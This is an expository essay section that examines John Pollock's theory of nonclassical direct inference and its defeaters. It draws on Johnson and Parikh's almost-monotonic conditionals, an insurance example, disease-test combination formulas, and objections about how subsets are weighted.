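### Johnson and Parikh's result

In *Probabilistic Conditionals Are Almost Monotonic* (2007), Matthew Johnson and Rohit Parikh of the City University of New York prove a similar result without Pollock's proportion function. They dated their paper three weeks before Pollock's 2007 draft and do not cite him. They study conditionals such as "if it's a bird, it flies". They take "if B, then A" to mean that the probability of A given B is high, and ask whether it stays high when we add a further condition X.

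A proportion that holds in a set need not hold in its subsets. Of the 25 prime numbers up to 100, 24 are odd, but only one of the two primes below 4 is odd. Nearly all birds fly, but no penguins do. Johnson and Parikh point out that "birds fly" would nevertheless be useless if any further information could overturn it, because we almost always know more about a bird than that it is a bird.

In Johnson and Parikh's finite example, B has 200,000 members, of which 190,000, or 95%, are A. We choose a subset X by flipping a fair coin for each member. On average X contains 95,000 As, with a standard deviation of about 218, and 5,000 non-As, with a standard deviation of 50. Even if X has three standard deviations too few As and three too many non-As, 94.8% of it is still A. Johnson and Parikh conclude that the proportion stays above this level with a probability of more than 99.74%. This figure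 is cautious; the formula for the spread over all subsets gives about 99.98%. "Usually" here means for most subsets, counting each equally. They add that a similar result holds if we roll a die for each member and include it only on a six. The subsets are then smaller, and the spread of the proportion is a little more than twice as large.

The infinite case uses the whole numbers as B and measures a set by its density, the value that its share of the first n numbers approaches as n grows. The even numbers, for example, have density 1/2. Some sets have no density because their share never approaches a single value. Suppose that A has density p, and again choose X by flipping a coin for every number. With probability 1, X has density 1/2 and the part of A in X has density p/2, so the share of X that is A is (p/2)/(1/2) = p. "Usually" now means with probability 1 over the coin flips. The same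 holds if B is an infinite set of whole numbers instead of all of them.

This conclusion is stronger than Pollock's because the agreement is exact. The proof uses the strong law of large numbers, which relies on countable additivity. This does not conflict with the earlier argument against countable additivity, because Johnson and Parikh assume countable additivity for the coin flips and not for densities.

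Their setting is narrower, though. Density depends on the order of the numbers, as we saw when the list was rearranged to put two odd numbers before each even one, and possible drivers have no natural order. There may also be too many possible drivers to list. Johnson and Parikh leave open whether their result extends to classes too large to list, to true measures in place of density, or to other ways of choosing X. So they have shown that agreement can hold almost without exception in an infinite class, but not that it does for nomic probabilities.

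They also answer the complaint that a rule which only usually works is not sound. Anyone who accepts "if B, then A" already accepts a claim that holds in only 95% of cases, so it would be odd to reject a rule that holds in 99.74%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 95% is a share of the members of B, while the 99.74% is a share of its subsets. The second figure matters only if the conditions we actually add resemble subsets chosen by coin flips.

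### Exceptions to a probability of 1

A probability of 1 allows exceptions, even infinitely many. Pollock's example is the probability that a real number is irrational (not a ratio of two whole numbers), which is plausibly 1 although there are infinitely many rational numbers. The better reason for this is that the rational numbers have a total length of zero. Pollock's own reason is that the irrational numbers are infinitely more numerous, which isn't quite sufficient, because some sets contain as many numbers as the whole real line and still have a total length of zero.

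The principle of agreement also has infinitely many exceptions. The accident rate is 100% among Maryland drivers who have an accident and own a Ford, among those who have an accident and are left-handed, and for every other subproperty of "Maryland driver who has an accident."

Such exceptions matter once we learn we are dealing with one. The probability that twice a real number is irrational is 1, but it is 0 if the number is rational. The standard definition of conditional probability cannot express this, because it would divide by the probability that a real number is rational, which is 0. Pollock instead takes conditional probabilities as basic, an approach he traces to Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. On this approach, a probability of 1 can fall to 0 when we add a condition that has probability 0. For example, the probability that a subproperty of B has an accident rate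 close to 7% is 1, but it falls to 0 if we learn that everyone with the subproperty has an accident.

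## From nearly all subproperties to the one in question

The principle of agreement is about subproperties in general, but we want an estimate for one of them, the property of being a Maryland driver with a girlfriend named Martha. Pollock gets this estimate by applying the statistical syllogism to properties instead of things. The premises "most Gs are F" and "this is a G" become "most subproperties of B have a proportion of A within δ of p" and "C is a subproperty of B", where C is the property in question and δ is again a margin above zero.

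Suppose that prob(A/B) is p, which we know from accident statistics, and that C is by definition a subproperty of B. The argument has five steps.

1. Nearly all subsets of a large finite class have a proportion of A within δ of the proportion in the whole class. (Mathematics, proved by counting.)
2. If the class is infinite, the subsets that agree with it to within δ make up a proportion 1 of all its subsets. (Mathematics, but it depends on Pollock's assumptions about infinite classes, and his proof has a gap.)
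3. The probability that a subproperty of B has a proportion of A within δ of p is therefore 1. (Mathematics, if nomic probabilities are proportions of possible cases.)
4. We may provisionally believe that prob(A/C) is within δ of p. (A rule of reasoning, the statistical syllogism.)
5. Since we can say this for every margin δ, we may provisionally believe that prob(A/C) is exactly p. (A rule of reasoning, which lets us combine the conclusions we have drawn.)

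The result is the principle of nonclassical direct inference:

*If C is a subproperty of B and prob(A/B) = p, it is defeasibly reasonable to expect that prob(A/C) = p.*

Pollock calls p the "expectable value" of prob(A/C). He uses the term as shorthand for four linked claims: the theorem about finite classes, its infinite counterpart, the statement about nomic probabilities and the rule of reasoning. An expectable value is a value that nearly all the cases come close to, unlike an expected value in statistics, which is an average.

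The principle also has a second form, which lets C be any property and estimates prob(A/B and C). Having a girlfriend named Martha is not a subproperty of being a Maryland driver, since many men with such girlfriends live elsewhere. But being a Maryland driver with a girlfriend named Martha is one, because anyone who has both features is a Maryland driver. The two forms therefore allow the same inferences.

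Since the probability is 1, the reason is as strong as a reason based on the statistical syllogism can be. It is still defeasible, because a probability of 1 allows infinitely many exceptions. The syllogism also requires that "has a proportion of A within δ of p" be projectible, which Pollock assumes without argument.

Some people object that they will make this estimate only once, so they don't care how well the rule does in general. Pollock replies that "all cases are single cases". Anyone who follows the rule in single cases will tend to get them right, and he thinks we cannot ask for a firmer guarantee from a rule that allows exceptions. This is a fair reply to someone who wants certainty, but it assumes that the cases in which we use the rule resemble the ones in which it succeeds.

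### From "approximately" to "exactly"

The step from "within every margin of p" to "exactly p" has no counterpart in finite classes, where exact matches become rarer and near matches more common as the numbers grow. The binomial formula in Pollock's 2007 draft gives the share of samples with a given accident rate. For a large sample of N possible drivers, the share with a rate of exactly p is about 1/√(2πNp(1−p)), so it falls to a tenth when the sample becomes a hundred times as large.

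| Drivers in the sample | Samples with exactly 7% | Samples within one percentage point of 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16% | all but a minute fraction |

The best guess at the exact accident rate in a sample of a million possible drivers is 7%, but that guess would almost certainly be wrong.

In an infinite class, countable additivity would give exact agreement a probability of 1, but Pollock rejects countable additivity. With only finite additivity, his axioms allow the probability of exact agreement to be anything from 0 to 1, so he cannot apply the statistical syllogism to exact agreement directly.

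Instead, Pollock applies it once for each margin and observes that the conclusions "jointly entail" the exact value. This entailment holds because 0.07 is the only number within every positive distance of 0.07. But the practice of combining infinitely many defeasible conclusions needs defending.

Combining even finitely many reasonable conclusions can lead to a false one. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, we have a very good reason to believe of each ticket that it will lose. If we combine these beliefs, we conclude that no ticket will win, which we know is false. Kyburg, who devised this paradox, concluded that we are not always entitled to combine beliefs that are reasonable one at a time. Pollock's theory handles such conflicts through what he calls collective defeat. If several defeasible conclusions cannot all be true and none takes priority, we may not draw any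 of them. The conclusions about margins can all be true, so collective defeat does not rule them out, and Pollock's theory appears to allow us to combine them.

But the absence of a conflict does not make the combined conclusion likely. For the quantity 0.07 + 1/m, where m is a whole number, the proportion was also 1 for every margin, yet no value of m gave exactly 0.07. We would not combine the conclusions in that case, because we can see that the result is false, but we can't tell whether it is false for prob(A/C).

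Pollock's argument for the infinite principle makes this worse. It starts from the share of subsets that agree approximately with a large finite class and concludes that the proportion is the same in an infinite one. The argument doesn't depend on the agreement being approximate. The share of subsets that agree exactly tends to 0 as a finite class grows, so the same reasoning would make the proportion of exact matches in an infinite class 0. The statistical syllogism would then give us as strong a reason to believe that prob(A/C) is *not* exactly 0.07 as it gives us for any of the margins. Because the argument has a gap, it does not establish this either, but anyone who accepts it for approximate agreement needs some reason to reject it for exact agreement. Johnson and Parikh's coin flips gave exact agreement with probability 1, so the proportion of exact matches depends on assumptions about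 infinite classes that Pollock leaves open.

We lose little by stopping at "approximately p", since we can make the margin as small as we like. If an insurer pays $10,000 for each accident, the average cost per driver is $700 at a probability of 0.07, and an error of 0.0001 in that probability changes the cost by only $1. Even if we multiply 300 probabilities, each off by at most 0.00001, the product is off by at most 0.003. Finite additivity is also enough to ensure that, with probability 1, all 300 approximations hold together.

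However, we could not use a conclusion such as "prob(A/C) is between 0.0699 and 0.0701" as the starting point for another inference, because the rule requires an exact figure for prob(A/B). Pollock proved his general theorem only for linear equations, although he thought it could probably be extended to inequalities. For direct inference alone, the extension is simple because the margins add up. Pollock's theory needs some such extension anyway, since the 0.07 itself comes from statistics and has a margin of error.

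Without countable additivity, Pollock would also have to weaken one of his main claims, that inferences of this kind produce correct conclusions with probability 1. He could say this only about the approximate conclusions.

### The equivalence with independence

The count of arrangements in finite classes linked direct inference to statistical independence. The probability calculus gives a short general proof of the link. If prob(C/B) is greater than 0, then

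prob(A/B and C) = prob(A/B) exactly when prob(A and C/B) = prob(A/B) × prob(C/B).

The left-hand equation is what nonclassical direct inference tells us to expect, and the right-hand equation says that A and C are independent within B. The proof uses only the multiplication rule:

prob(A and C/B) = prob(A/B and C) × prob(C/B).

Suppose that prob(A/B and C) equals prob(A/B). Substituting prob(A/B) for prob(A/B and C) in the multiplication rule gives the equation for independence. Now suppose instead that A and C are independent within B. Then prob(A/B and C) × prob(C/B) equals prob(A/B) × prob(C/B), since both equal prob(A and C/B). Dividing both sides by prob(C/B), which is not 0, gives prob(A/B and C) = prob(A/B).

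Pollock illustrates default independence with the Xian, a fictional Chinese car. One plant makes 33% of all Xians, and 85% of all Xians have power door locks. Of the Xians that come from that plant and have power locks, 30% have a defective door lock, compared with 1% of all other Xians. The overall defect rate depends on the share of Xians that both come from the plant and have power locks, which nobody has counted. Most people would estimate this share by multiplying 0.33 by 0.85, which gives 28%. The overall defect rate is then 0.3 × 0.28 + 0.01 × 0.72, or about 9%. Without the assumption of independence, the share could be anywhere from 18% to 33%, and the overall defect rate from about 6% to 11%.

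Anyone who multiplies 0.33 by 0.85 assumes that 85% of the Xians from this plant have power locks, the same proportion as among all Xians. This is nonclassical direct inference from all Xians to those from one plant. The axioms alone allow any proportion from about 55% to 100% for the plant's Xians.

Perhaps people who accept default independence "balk at" direct inference, as Pollock puts it, because the first seems only to deny that two things are connected, while the second seems to claim knowledge of the rate in a class that nobody has studied. Any evidence that how the plants operate has no connection with power locks would support the figure of 85% for this plant as strongly as it supports independence, so they couldn't defend the difference by saying that they assume independence only after finding such evidence.

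We could consistently reject both assumptions, but we would then have to give up the 9% estimate and, as Pollock points out, most of the complex probabilities that people calculate in practice. The equivalence therefore gives people who already assume independence by default a reason to accept the other assumption, but it gives others no reason to start assuming independence.

The condition that prob(C/B) be greater than 0 also matters, though Pollock left it out of the theorem in his 2007 draft and calls it a "slight qualification" in the later versions that include it. If prob(C/B) is 0, then prob(A and C/B) is 0 too, and the equation for independence holds whatever prob(A/B and C) is, so A and C would count as independent even if every C were A.

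The qualification is slight for the boyfriends of Marthas, who make up some small positive share of the drivers, but not for a single driver, who presumably makes up a proportion 0 of all possible drivers. For a single driver, direct inference supports a conclusion that independence does not, so accepting only default independence does not commit a person to direct inference in that case.

### From the class to a named driver

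Suppose Ryan is a twenty-year-old Maryland driver whose girlfriend is named Martha, and his insurer wants to know the probability that he will have an accident this year. K now stands for what the insurer believes on good grounds, and this singular probability is the proportion of the possible worlds where K is true in which Ryan has an accident this year.

Pollock's papers differ on what belongs in K. In *Probabilities for AI*, K contains everything the agent is warranted in believing, meaning everything it would be justified in believing after doing all the relevant reasoning. In the *Synthese* version, K contains everything the agent knows. Only the first version can include well-supported beliefs that are false, because whatever is known is true. If Ryan is really seventeen but has shown the insurer a convincing forged license, the insurer may be warranted in believing that he is twenty,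 but it cannot know this. The first version seems better suited to making decisions, since the insurer cannot tell which of its well-supported beliefs are false.

As with Flint, we first rewrite the singular probability as a generic one:

PROB(Ryan has an accident) = prob(x has an accident / x is Ryan, and K).

The left-hand side is a proportion of possible worlds. The right-hand side is a proportion of pairs, each consisting of a world in which K is true and Ryan as he is in that world. Every such world belongs to exactly one pair, and the pair counts as an accident case exactly when Ryan has an accident in that world. The Crossproduct Principle guarantees that the two proportions are equal, because we form the pairs by combining the class of worlds with a class that contains only Ryan. Ryan makes up the whole of that second class, so we multiply the proportion of worlds by 1. We need the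 principle because one-to-one matching does not guarantee equal proportions in infinite classes.

The property "being Ryan, while K is true" has infinitely many instances, even though there is only one Ryan, because each instance is Ryan in a different possible world. K leaves open the weather on every day of the year, the condition of every road and the movements of every other driver, so infinitely many possible worlds fit what the insurer believes. In some of them a truck skids into Ryan's car in January, and in others he drives all year without an accident.

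If K described the world in every detail, which would take more information than any insurer has, only one world would fit K. The proportion would then be 0 or 1, as in Kyburg's class containing only Flint.

The rest of the derivation of classical direct inference goes as before. K includes the fact that Ryan is a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland, so "being Ryan, while K is true" is a subproperty of B, and we may provisionally expect his probability of an accident to be 0.07. The inference goes from B to Ryan without passing through the boyfriends of Marthas. The insurer can ignore everything else it knows about him, such as his eye color and phone number, just as it ignores his girlfriend's name, unless it has a reason to think that the information matters.

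Pollock defines conditional singular probabilities similarly. The probability that Ryan has an accident if he becomes a courier is the proportion of worlds in which he has an accident among those in which K is true and he becomes a courier. Because singular probabilities are, as Pollock puts it, "generic probabilities in disguise", the class-to-class rule applies to them too. If we put Ryan's probability of an accident at 0.12 given that he becomes a courier, we may provisionally expect it to be the same given that he becomes a courier for a company with a green logo.

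Pollock compares his definition with Rudolf Carnap's logical probability from the early 1950s. Carnap also took the possibilities left open by the evidence and measured the share in which a proposition is true, but he wanted logic alone to determine how to measure it. For Pollock, the proportions depend on statistical laws that could have been different and have to be discovered by observation.

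## Checking for information that overrides the estimate

We can keep the 7% estimate for the boyfriends of Marthas only as long as we know nothing that overrides it. Every check below derives from one defeater for the statistical syllogism, which is learning that a thing belongs to a narrower class where the expected feature is less common. Pollock thinks the syllogism needs no other basic defeater.

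In direct inference, we expect the rate of A among Cs to be close to p, the rate among Bs. When we learn something new about C, we count again, including only the subproperties that fit the new information. If nearly all of them have a rate other than p, that rate replaces p.

### A known rate for a class in between

We first look for a class D that contains C, lies within B, and for which the rate of A is known. If prob(A/D) is s rather than p, we should expect prob(A/C) to be s. Pollock calls this subproperty defeat. In practice it amounts to Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class, but here the rule follows from the count.

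Suppose we want the accident rate for couriers with a girlfriend named Martha, and we know that 10,000 of the 100,000 Maryland drivers are couriers and that the couriers' accident rate is 12%. Nearly all subsets of the drivers have a rate close to 7%, and nearly all subsets of the couriers have a rate close to 12%. Both statements can be true because only one in 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets of the drivers consists entirely of couriers. We know that the couriers with a girlfriend named Martha form one of these rare subsets, so we should expect their rate to be 12%.

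A class in between has no effect if its rate is unknown or also 7%. A class that only partly overlaps B is not in between and needs a different check.

Since direct inference is equivalent to default independence, subproperty defeat also applies when we multiply two probabilities. In Pollock's example, 15% of vertebrates are more than a year old and 80% are fish, so by default we expect 12% of vertebrates to be fish more than a year old. He then adds that 20% of aquatic animals are more than a year old and revises the estimate to 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. This estimate is impossible because only 15% of vertebrates are more than a year old.

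One fault in the example is that aquatic animals include crabs and octopuses, so "aquatic animal" does not lie between "fish" and "vertebrate". Replacing it with "aquatic vertebrate" is not enough, because aquatic vertebrates include all fish. They therefore make up at least 80% of vertebrates, and 20% of them is at least 16% of vertebrates.

Suppose that 30% of vertebrates are more than a year old, half are fish, and 40% of aquatic vertebrates are more than a year old. Without the 40% figure, we would expect 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of vertebrates to be fish more than a year old. With it, we should expect 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

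To see why, suppose there are 1,000 vertebrates, of which 600 are aquatic, and 500 of those 600 are fish. Suppose also that 240 of the aquatic vertebrates are more than a year old. In nearly all the ways of choosing which 500 of the 600 are fish, about 200 of the fish are more than a year old. The standard deviation of that number is 4.5, so the original estimate of 150 is eleven standard deviations too low. For it to be correct, 90 of the 100 other aquatic vertebrates would have to be more than a year old.

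### When both properties occur only in one part of the class

Sometimes we can work out the rate for a class in between without any statistics for it. Pollock describes a community whose building codes allow only commercial buildings to be grey and only commercial buildings to have more than one storey. Suppose that 10% of the buildings are grey and 25% are commercial. Since all the grey buildings are commercial, 40% of commercial buildings are grey. All the multi-storey buildings are commercial too, so we should expect 40% of them to be grey, rather than the 10% we would expect by direct inference from all buildings.

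Pollock calls this overlap defeat. The general rule is that if every B that is A is also D, and every B that is C is also D, then we should expect

prob(A/B and C) = prob(A/B) / prob(D/B).

Suppose there are 1,000 buildings, 250 of them commercial, and that the commercial ones include all 100 grey buildings and all 50 multi-storey ones. If being grey and being multi-storey were independent among all buildings, 5 buildings would be both. If they were independent among commercial buildings, 20 would be both. Both assumptions look natural, but they can't both be true, and Pollock remarks that we might not be able to choose between them by intuition alone. We can choose by counting the possible arrangements. In nearly all the ways of placing the grey and multi-storey buildings among the commercial ones, the number that are both is close to 20, give or take 3.

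In the shorter version of his paper, Pollock uses overlap to illustrate Kyburg's observation that direct inference and subproperty defeat do not make a complete theory. The observation is right, but overlap illustrates it poorly, because "commercial building" lies between "multi-storey building" and "building". This is therefore a case of subproperty defeat in which we calculate the middle rate instead of looking it up. The shorter version also misprints the formula. It gives the ratio as prob(B/C and D), which would make 40% the probability that a multi-storey commercial thing is a building. *Probabilities for AI* has the correct formula, and the version in *Synthese* leaves the principle out.

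There is always some property D that meets the two conditions. For example, every grey building and every multi-storey building is "grey or multi-storey". If the existence of such a property were enough, overlap would defeat practically every direct inference. Pollock therefore requires that we know of a specific D and pick it out by something other than A, B and C. The existence of some D follows from what we already knew, so it doesn't rule out any of the subproperties we were counting.

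A value that follows from the probability calculus overrides any estimate, so we don't need an estimate if we know how common "grey or multi-storey" is. Suppose that 10% of buildings are grey, 5% are multi-storey and 13% are one or the other or both. Then 10 + 5 − 13, or 2%, are both, so 40% of multi-storey buildings are grey. The overlap formula would wrongly give 0.10/0.13, or 77%.

### A second relevant condition

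Bernard has symptoms that indicate a disease with probability 0.6. He also tests positive on two unrelated tests, a blood test and a scan. Among people with his symptoms, the disease is present in 70% of those with a positive blood test and 75% of those with a positive scan. Nobody has studied people who test positive on both.

Direct inference gives the disease a probability of 0.7 based on people with a positive blood test and 0.75 based on those with a positive scan. Neither group contains the other, so subproperty defeat cannot settle the conflict. In 1990 Pollock treated this as collective defeat and drew no conclusion, much as Reichenbach had advised. Kyburg's theory would put the probability between 0.7 and 0.75. Pollock later found both answers unsatisfactory. Each positive result makes the disease more likely than it was on the symptoms alone, so the two together should make it more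 likely than either does separately.

He therefore looked for a way to calculate a new value from the known ones. Let r and s be the rates in the two groups, and let a be the base rate, the rate in the broader class that contains both. The value to expect is

Y = rs(1−a) / (a(1−r−s) + rs).

With r = 0.7, s = 0.75 and a = 0.6, this gives 0.21/0.255, or about 0.82. Pollock gives 0.875 for this example, both in print and in the drafts, but that is the value for a base rate of 0.5.

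The formula follows from applying the count twice, once to people with the disease and once to people without it. The table shows 1,000 people with Bernard's symptoms. The numbers of positive results are invented but fit the three known rates.

| Group | With the disease | Without it | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with the symptoms | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Positive blood test | 420 | 180 | 70% |
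| Positive scan | 480 | 160 | 75% |
| Positive on both (expected) | 336 | 72 | 82% |

Of the 600 people with the disease, 70% have a positive blood test and 80% have a positive scan. In nearly all arrangements of the results, about 56% of the 600, or 336 people, have both. By the same reasoning, about 72 of the 400 people without the disease also have both. So about 336 of the 408 people who test positive on both have the disease, or 82%. Other numbers of positive results also give 82%, as long as they fit the known rates.

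If the two tests were independent among all 1,000 people, only 384 would test positive on both. The expected number is 408 because people with the disease are more likely to test positive on each. The assumption that the tests are independent among people with the disease and among people without it therefore replaces the default assumption that they are independent in the whole class.

The formula is easier to follow in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. On the symptoms alone, the odds that Bernard has the disease are 1.5. A positive blood test multiplies them by 14/9, and a positive scan doubles them. Together they raise the odds to 14/3, which is a probability of 14/17, or 0.82. Statisticians routinely use Bayes's theorem to combine evidence this way when they assume that the tests are independent given the disease. Pollock adds an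 argument for making that assumption by default.

### Effects on direct inference

The function defeats direct inference whenever the second condition is relevant. Suppose that 5% of all drivers have an accident within the year, but 4% of all drivers with a girlfriend named Martha do. Combining these rates with the 7% for young men in Maryland gives 5.6% for young men in Maryland who have a girlfriend named Martha. If the rate for all drivers with a girlfriend named Martha were also 5%, the result would be 7%, as in ordinary direct inference. In general, Y equals r when s equals a.

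This also helps with a case that led Pollock to propose an extra kind of defeater in 1990. Suppose 98% of people with a certain enzyme in their blood have Roderick's syndrome, a fictional disease. The rate is also 98% among redheads with the enzyme, but only 32% among radiation patients with the enzyme. Jerome has the enzyme, has red hair and is having radiation therapy. The 32% should clearly take priority, but subproperty defeat does not block the inference from the redheads, because radiation patients with the enzyme are not a subclass of redheads with the enzyme. If we take everyone with the enzyme as the broader class, the base rate is 98%, and Y gives 32% for redheaded radiation patients with the enzyme. Subproperty defeat can use this estimate to block the inference from the redheads, so Pollock no longer needed the extra defeater.

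Y depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a disease has a base rate of 0.1, and a positive result on either of two tests raises the probability to 0.4. For a person who tests positive on both, Y gives 0.8. With a base rate of 0.5, it would give about 0.31, as if the second positive result were evidence against the disease. Joseph Halpern pointed out to Pollock that setting the base rate to 0.5 turns the function into Dempster's rule, a popular method for combining evidence. Pollock objects to the rule because it ignores base rates. When the base rate is unknown, he estimates it from r and s by solving three equations together.

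Pollock himself sometimes ignores the base rate in his calculations too. In *Joint Probabilities*, he combines readings from ten sensors, six of which report an event and four of which do not, and gives the result as 0.25 for a base rate of 0.15. But 0.25 is again the value for a base rate of 0.5. With 0.15, the odds in favor of the event are about two million to one, because each negative reading alone lowers the probability only a little below 0.15, while each positive one alone raises it to between 0.68 and 0.90. Such near certainty is reasonable only if the sensors make their mistakes independently.

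### A test with people as detectors

Pollock tested the function Y on 100 paragraphs of 100 words each. The word "box" occurred in 40 of them and "cat" in 35. Thirteen people looked for both words and had five seconds for each paragraph. Pollock treated each person as a detector of a word's absence. For example, he estimated the probability that "cat" was absent from a paragraph in which a person did not see it. He then used Y to predict the probability that a word was absent when neither of two people saw it, with base rates of absence of 0.6 for "box" and 0.65 for "cat".

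Thirteen people form 78 pairs, so two words gave 156 comparisons. The measured frequency divided by the predicted probability averaged 0.995, with a mean deviation of 0.013. Pollock considers this strong confirmation.

The result does favor Y over simple direct inference. Suppose that each person misses "cat" in a quarter of the paragraphs that contain it and never mistakenly sees it in the others. If one person does not see the word, the probability that it is absent is 88%. If a second person does not see it either, direct inference would leave the probability at 88%, while Y raises it to 97%.

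But the test is not very sensitive to shared mistakes. If both people missed the word in 10% of the paragraphs containing it, instead of the 6.25% expected if their mistakes were independent, the true figure would still be 95%, and the ratio would fall only to 0.98. The 156 comparisons also overlap heavily, since each person belongs to 12 pairs and everyone read the same paragraphs.

### Where the function fails

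Y is exact if a positive blood test doesn't change the probability of a positive scan, either among people with the disease or among people without it. If a positive blood test multiplies that probability by α among people with the disease and by β among people without it, the correct odds are the odds from Y multiplied by α/β. A reason to think one of these factors differs from 1 therefore defeats the estimate when we know nothing about the other.

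The function Y suits conditions that are effects or signs of A, such as test results, but not causes of A. Pollock's example is someone who is both poisoned and shot. Suppose that the base rate of death is 1%, and that half of those poisoned and half of those shot die. Y then gives a 99% probability of death. If the poison and the bullet act separately, the probability is only about 75%, because a quarter of the victims survive both. Here α is below 1, since a death is weaker evidence of poisoning if we know the victim was shot. Pollock concludes that Y gives only an upper limit in such cases.

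The function gives too low a value if some forms of the disease are easier to detect than others. A positive blood test then suggests an easily detected form, which makes a positive scan more likely, so α is above 1. If 400 of the 600 people with the disease tested positive on both tests instead of 336, then 85% of all those who tested positive on both would have the disease, not 82%. To correct this, Pollock applies the function to each form separately and adds the results.

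Shared false alarms have the opposite effect. Suppose a harmless infection can make both tests positive, and 144 people without the disease test positive on both instead of 72. Then 336 of the 480 people who test positive on both, or 70%, have the disease, so the scan adds nothing to the blood test. Pollock describes this as a case in which β is below 1, but by his own definition β is above 1 (here it is 2). If we know how reliable the tests are with and without the infection, we can again estimate the two cases separately and take a weighted average.

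When the same two tests bear on two diseases, such as lung cancer and viral pneumonia, they can meet the independence conditions for both only if the known probabilities satisfy a certain equation. Otherwise, unless we have a reason to favor one disease, we can't assume the conditions for either. Pollock's program can still find values to expect. In one example, it gives 0.66 and 0.59 for the two diagnoses, whereas Y would give 0.68 and 0.61.

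### Why the checks are not a complete list

Each of these checks solves the counting problem for one set of known probabilities. A different set can require a different answer, as the two diseases show, and there is no limit to the sets we might have. Pollock says that most of the useful principles are still "waiting to be discovered". His program can search for them, but only if we can express what we know as linear constraints. We often know that two properties are connected without being able to put a number on the connection. For example, two outputs of an electronic circuit may depend on the same input. The shared input is a reason to doubt an estimate that treats the outputs as independent, but it doesn't give us a better estimate.

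The checks also use only what we already know. Suppose that a drug causes a rash in 5% of patients, but in 40% of those who also take a certain antibiotic. Before anyone has studied the combination, the checks may not reveal a problem, and direct inference gives 5% for patients who take both. Pollock accepts that there are some exceptions like this, because some statistical laws are basic and we cannot predict them from other probabilities. Once we know such a law, subproperty defeat blocks the 5% estimate for narrower classes too, such as left-handed patients who take both drugs.

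Pollock concludes that we can predict most failures of direct inference from his other principles, and that most inferences that take account of the basic laws will be correct. But we can take account of only the basic laws we know, and he began from the problem that we know very few of the probabilities we need.

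## Whether the property in question can be treated as typical

The 7% estimate for the boyfriends of Marthas assumes that we may treat them as a typical subclass of the drivers until we learn otherwise. But their number is clearly not typical, since nearly all subsets of the 100,000 drivers contain about half the drivers, and there are only 200 of these boyfriends.

Pollock accepts that counting subsets by size in this way leads to his Indifference Principle, under which we should expect half of a class to have a property if we know nothing about how common the property is in that class. He adds that the principle is seldom useful, because we usually ask how common a property is only when we have reason to expect a figure other than one half. But the principle of agreement comes from counting the same subsets. If that count is a poor guide to the size of the subclasses that interest us, we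 need a reason to trust it as a guide to their composition.

### What we count equally

One reason is that agreement hardly depends on size among large subsets. Suppose we give some subsets more weight than others but treat all members of B alike, so that subsets of the same size have the same weight. Among subsets of a given size, the average accident rate is 7%, and the rates vary less as the size grows. So if nearly all the weight falls on large subsets, nearly all of it falls on subsets that agree with B. For example, if every size from 1 to 100,000 has the same total weight, about 99% of the weight falls on subsets with an accident rate within one percentage point of 7%.

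Agreement also depends less than indifference on how we describe the alternatives. If we divide the drivers into those with a girlfriend named Martha and those without, indifference gives each group one half. If we divide them into those with a girlfriend named Martha, those with another girlfriend and those with none, it gives each group one third. Under either division, agreement would still lead us to expect 7% of the boyfriends of Marthas to have an accident. Thorn notes that the results of Pollock's theory can vary with how we represent what we know, and he thinks the indifference principles particularly suggest this problem.

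However, treating all members of B alike means treating drivers who have an accident the same as those who do not. Suppose instead that we choose the number of drivers in the subset who have an accident separately from the number who do not. The first can be anything from 0 to 7,000 and the second anything from 0 to 93,000, with every value equally likely. Only about 14% of the weight then falls on subsets with an accident rate within one percentage point of 7%.

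Making B larger does not help. The calculation is simplest when half the members of B are As. Let u be the share of the As that a subset of B includes, and v the share of the non-As. The proportion of A in the subset is then u/(u+v), which lies between 0.45 and 0.55 when u/v lies between 9/11 and 11/9. If all pairs of values of u and v from 0 to 1 get equal weight, ratios below 9/11 get a total weight of 9/22, and so do ratios above 11/9. That leaves a weight of 2/11, or about 18%, for proportions within 0.05 of one half, however many members B has.

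Giving all subsets equal weight amounts to flipping a coin to decide whether each driver has the property, regardless of whether he has an accident, so u and v are almost always nearly equal. Letting u and v vary separately suits a property that may be connected with accidents to some unknown degree. A defender of agreement can reply that if we know of no connection, we have no reason to treat the two groups of drivers differently. But the coin flips represent a property with no connection to accidents, and we know only that we haven't found one.

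Pollock sometimes heard the objection that his proofs contain a hidden assumption about uniform distributions. He replied, "I gave the proof. Where is the gap supposed to be?" He is right about the theorem for finite classes, which only states how many subsets there are of each kind. The assumption enters later, when we use the share of agreeing subsets as the strength of a reason for a belief about one particular property.

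Suppose we survey 50 of the 200 boyfriends of Marthas and find that 20 had an accident. If we give equal weight to every 200-member subset that contains these 50 men, the average accident rate among the other 150 members is still about 7%, because 6,980 of the remaining 99,950 drivers have an accident. Most people would expect a much higher rate. Pollock does not have to accept this result, since he can use the survey as statistical evidence about prob(A/C) and drop the original estimate. But the result shows that equal weights do not represent ignorance about whether C is relevant to A. The survey can raise our estimate much only if we had already given appreciable weight to subsets whose accident rates are not close to B's.

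### Properties that we can describe

Infinite classes raise a further problem. Every description is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so we could list all possible descriptions, starting with the shortest. Georg Cantor proved that nobody can list all the subsets of an infinite class. The properties we can describe therefore correspond to a vanishingly small part of the subsets. The exceptions to the principle of agreement also have a probability of 0, so the properties we can describe might all be exceptions.

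Even a finite class can have more than enough exceptional subsets for every description to pick out a different one. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible descriptions of up to 1,000 characters. About 10²¹⁰⁷ subsets of the 100,000 drivers are exceptions because they consist entirely of men who have an accident.

In practice, a language with the word "not" always has some descriptions that fit the principle of agreement. For example, if few drivers own a Ferrari, the drivers who do not own one are nearly the whole class and have nearly the same accident rate. But this does not help much with rare properties, such as having a girlfriend named Martha.

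For example, half of the whole numbers are even, and if we choose a set of whole numbers by flipping a coin for each one, the probability is 1 that half of its members are even. But half of the sets we can describe as "multiples of m" are exceptions. If m is odd, half of its multiples are even, but if m is even, all of them are.

Pollock raises a version of this problem himself. He grants that the cases that interest us are "highly structured" and that logic cannot rule out that they are all exceptions. He replies that an arbitrary set of cases has probability 0 of containing only exceptions, and that we cannot ask for a better guarantee from defeasible reasoning.

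This reply relies on the set of properties that interest us being a typical set of properties, which is the original assumption at a higher level. The reply is also too weak, because even if the properties that interest us are not all exceptions, half of them might be, as with the multiples of m.

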